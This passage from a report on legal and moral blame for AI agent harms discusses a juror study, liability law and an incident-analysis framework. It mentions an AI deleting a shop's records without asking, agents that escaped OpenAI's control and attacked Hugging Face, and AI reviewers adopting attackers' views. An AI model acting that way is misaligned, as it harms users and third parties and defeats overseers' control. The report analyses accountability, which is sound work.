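To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two-thirds of the jurors a rule with a cut-off and the rest only rules without one. Two of the cut-offs were those for defendants in the table. The other two deny the victim any compensation, one if the victim is at fault at all and the other at 50% fault. After learning about a cut-off, jurors moved across it in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), nine times in the victim's favour. Jurors in the comparison group, who didn't know about the cut-offs, crossed them in 3 of 131 answers (2.3%).

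None of the four rules had a significant effect alone. Combined, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the cut-off by about 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. So jurors may adjust their findings a little. The study can't rule out larger effects for particular rules, and many answers were too far from a cut-off to test this well. For the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault, only 23% of answers fell in the range the researchers wanted.

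The few jurors who crossed a cut-off did not give the money as a reason. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Another raised a deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, newly assuming, without any support in the story, that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe.

An AI judge might do the same if its prompt mentions the consequences of a finding. A company could test for this by comparing the judge's findings on the same record with and without the legal threshold. Nobody in this study deliberated with other jurors or decided a real case, so the results are also only a rough guide to what juries would do.

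The jurors were more consistent about who was more at fault than about exact percentages. Each had answered yes-or-no questions about whether a party contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When one contributing party had more yes answers than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% expected by chance. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, not far above the 27% expected by chance. Because a party's percentage can easily move by 10 points, it is a poor basis for a rule that depends on the exact figure.

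### The moral crumple zone and the missing developer

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while in Elish's comparison the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. AIhub calls this a "structural position", so it depends on where someone stands in an organisation rather than how badly they behaved.

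Nguyen and colleagues see a connection with blame leakage. By the first benchmark, some of the AI's share went to the user in 48 of the 97 answers. But some also went to the victim in 40 of them, and victims are not usually operators. (The shop owner in the data-loss story is both, since he managed the server.) The study therefore supports the idea that people other than the deployer can end up with an AI's share of the blame, but only part of that share goes where Elish's term suggests.

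Other writers worry mainly that developers will escape legal liability, even though people in the bank-hacking experiments saw a negligent developer as a major cause. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for companies that develop AI models. Another article in Just Security discusses criminal law, which usually requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully. Such proof is hard to find if a developer could not predict what its model would do.

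These two concerns are compatible, since the operator may have to answer for the harm because the developer escapes liability. But they can also occur separately, because a moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person, whereas a liability gap may leave nobody to sue or punish. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard on how such a gap could arise. Someone gives an agent a task, the agent divides it among thousands of other agents, and afterwards no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

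Weinstock and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, much as medieval English law sorted animals. They compare a city's chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the little harm it does. They compare a system that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf.

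Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but it doesn't fit very well. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but everyone knew they belonged to OpenAI, so they were more like pit bulls that had got loose. Confusing the wolf and pit bull scenarios would help a developer by making an incident with an identifiable owner look like one without an identifiable owner.

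### American law on agents that act alone

Under current American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, an AI system cannot be a defendant. California's AB 316 also bars people from disclaiming responsibility by pointing to an AI's autonomy (Srinivasan, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues report that a Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 covers certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions and divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, assigning none to the software.

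There is less guidance at the federal level. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which is still only a bill, would create a federal framework for agents that act for consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

PYMNTS expects courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed an agent authorised what it did, instead of treating the AI as an independent legal actor. In a case against the software company Workday, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. In practice, this meant that Workday itself could be liable, as well as the employers.

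*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, by the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), describes a Stanford white paper that similarly concludes that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. This principle doesn't determine which company should pay, a problem that is hardest when agents from several developers work together and no human directly authorised the combination. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could make all the developers jointly liable, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise. This presumption would be easy to apply, but it could put the burden on a company whose agent gave sensible orders that another company's agent carried out badly.

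Srinivasan also wants logs of every handoff between agents and a standard way to identify each agent's developer. Without that identification, even a perfect log wouldn't let anyone trace a harmful action to a company.

### A framework for analysing agent incidents

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a list of factors for investigators to check and the records needed to check them. They sort the causes of incidents into three categories and adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident.

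**System factors** come from how developers built the agent and are the same wherever it runs. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). For example, a security scanner in the scaffolding may fail to detect malicious instructions.

**Contextual factors** are specific to the situation. The task may be unclear, the agent may have access to more tools than it needs, or a web page may give it false information. In one example, a customer-service agent usually gives good advice based on a customer's past orders, but gives generic advice when a limit on requests stops it from looking them up.

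**Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the other two kinds of factor. This is useful for an AI judge, which might otherwise stop at the agent's bad decision without looking for its causes.

The data-loss story has factors of every kind. Each suggests a different fix, and an investigator would need a different record to confirm it.

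| Factor | What happened | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Nothing made the AI ask before deleting files | Documentation of the scaffolding, and access to test it |
| Contextual: task | The request didn't mention the shop's data | The user's prompt |
| Contextual: tools | One password gave access to both businesses' files | The server's account settings |
| Contextual: information | The files had no clear labels | A copy of the file list as the AI saw it |
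| Cognitive | The AI assumed that old orders were irrelevant | The AI's reasoning and its log of commands |

Ezell and colleagues group the records investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They recommend that developers and deployers keep these records and provide them on request. Public incident databases are of limited use for finding causes because they are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

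Some factors could go in more than one category. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to put such a factor wherever it best helps them find a fix. That works for preventing accidents but less well for deciding who pays, because a system factor usually points to the developer and a contextual one often points to the user or deployer. In the data-loss story, the AI's power to delete everything on the server could be a system factor, if the fault was in its design, or a contextual one, if the fault was in how the restaurant owner set it up.

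The categories also don't clearly cover a company's decisions. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues mention has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation's influence. Their own categories cover the agent and its surroundings, so an investigator would need to add one for a decision by staff to keep a suspicious test running, as happened at OpenAI in June.

### What an automated review should state

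A verdict such as "the agent caused the loss" is hard to challenge because it doesn't include the judge's assumptions. The European rules, the juror study and the analysis framework suggest what a better verdict would need to contain. The next table shows a possible example for the data-loss story, with an invented probability and day.

| What to state | Example | How someone could challenge it |
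|---|---|---|
| The exact harm | The AI deleted the shop's order records, which took months to reconstruct | The shop owner could show that other records were lost too |
| What would have happened otherwise | If the AI had asked first, the restaurant owner would probably have refused (80%) | The deployer could argue that he didn't know whose files they were |
| How the judge knows | It read the log and reran nothing | Either side could ask for a rerun |
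| Which duties applied | The shop owner had promised to manage the server properly | His lawyer could dispute what he promised |
| What was missing | Documentation on when the AI asks for permission | The deployer could supply it |
| When the evidence reached the reporting threshold | Day 3, at 50% | An authority could argue that suspicion was enough on day 1 |

The judge should give its probability as a number and keep every earlier estimate with its date. A final "yes" doesn't show whether the company could have reported two weeks earlier. The earlier estimates also help expose numbers that changed without any change in the reasons, like the juror's move from 50% to 49%.

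If the review also assigns fault, it should state who takes over any share given to the AI. For the juror who gave the AI 65%, the choice of who takes over that share was worth $65,000. Ranking the parties and explaining the ranking would be safer than producing exact percentages. If a company or court needs percentages, the judge should give a range and point out any legal cut-off that falls inside it. For example, if the deployer's range is 45% to 55%, the evidence is not enough to determine whether the 51% rule applies.

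A review should also name the model that produced it, include the full prompt, and state who chose the records. AI reviewers of the Hugging Face transcripts sometimes adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and no outsider could detect this without the transcripts. A victim who wants to contest a finding that they were 25% at fault would likewise need the records behind it. Under the European rules, the provider investigates its own system and will usually hold most of the evidence, so an authority that receives its report should ask for the records the judge read and the judge's intermediate estimates.
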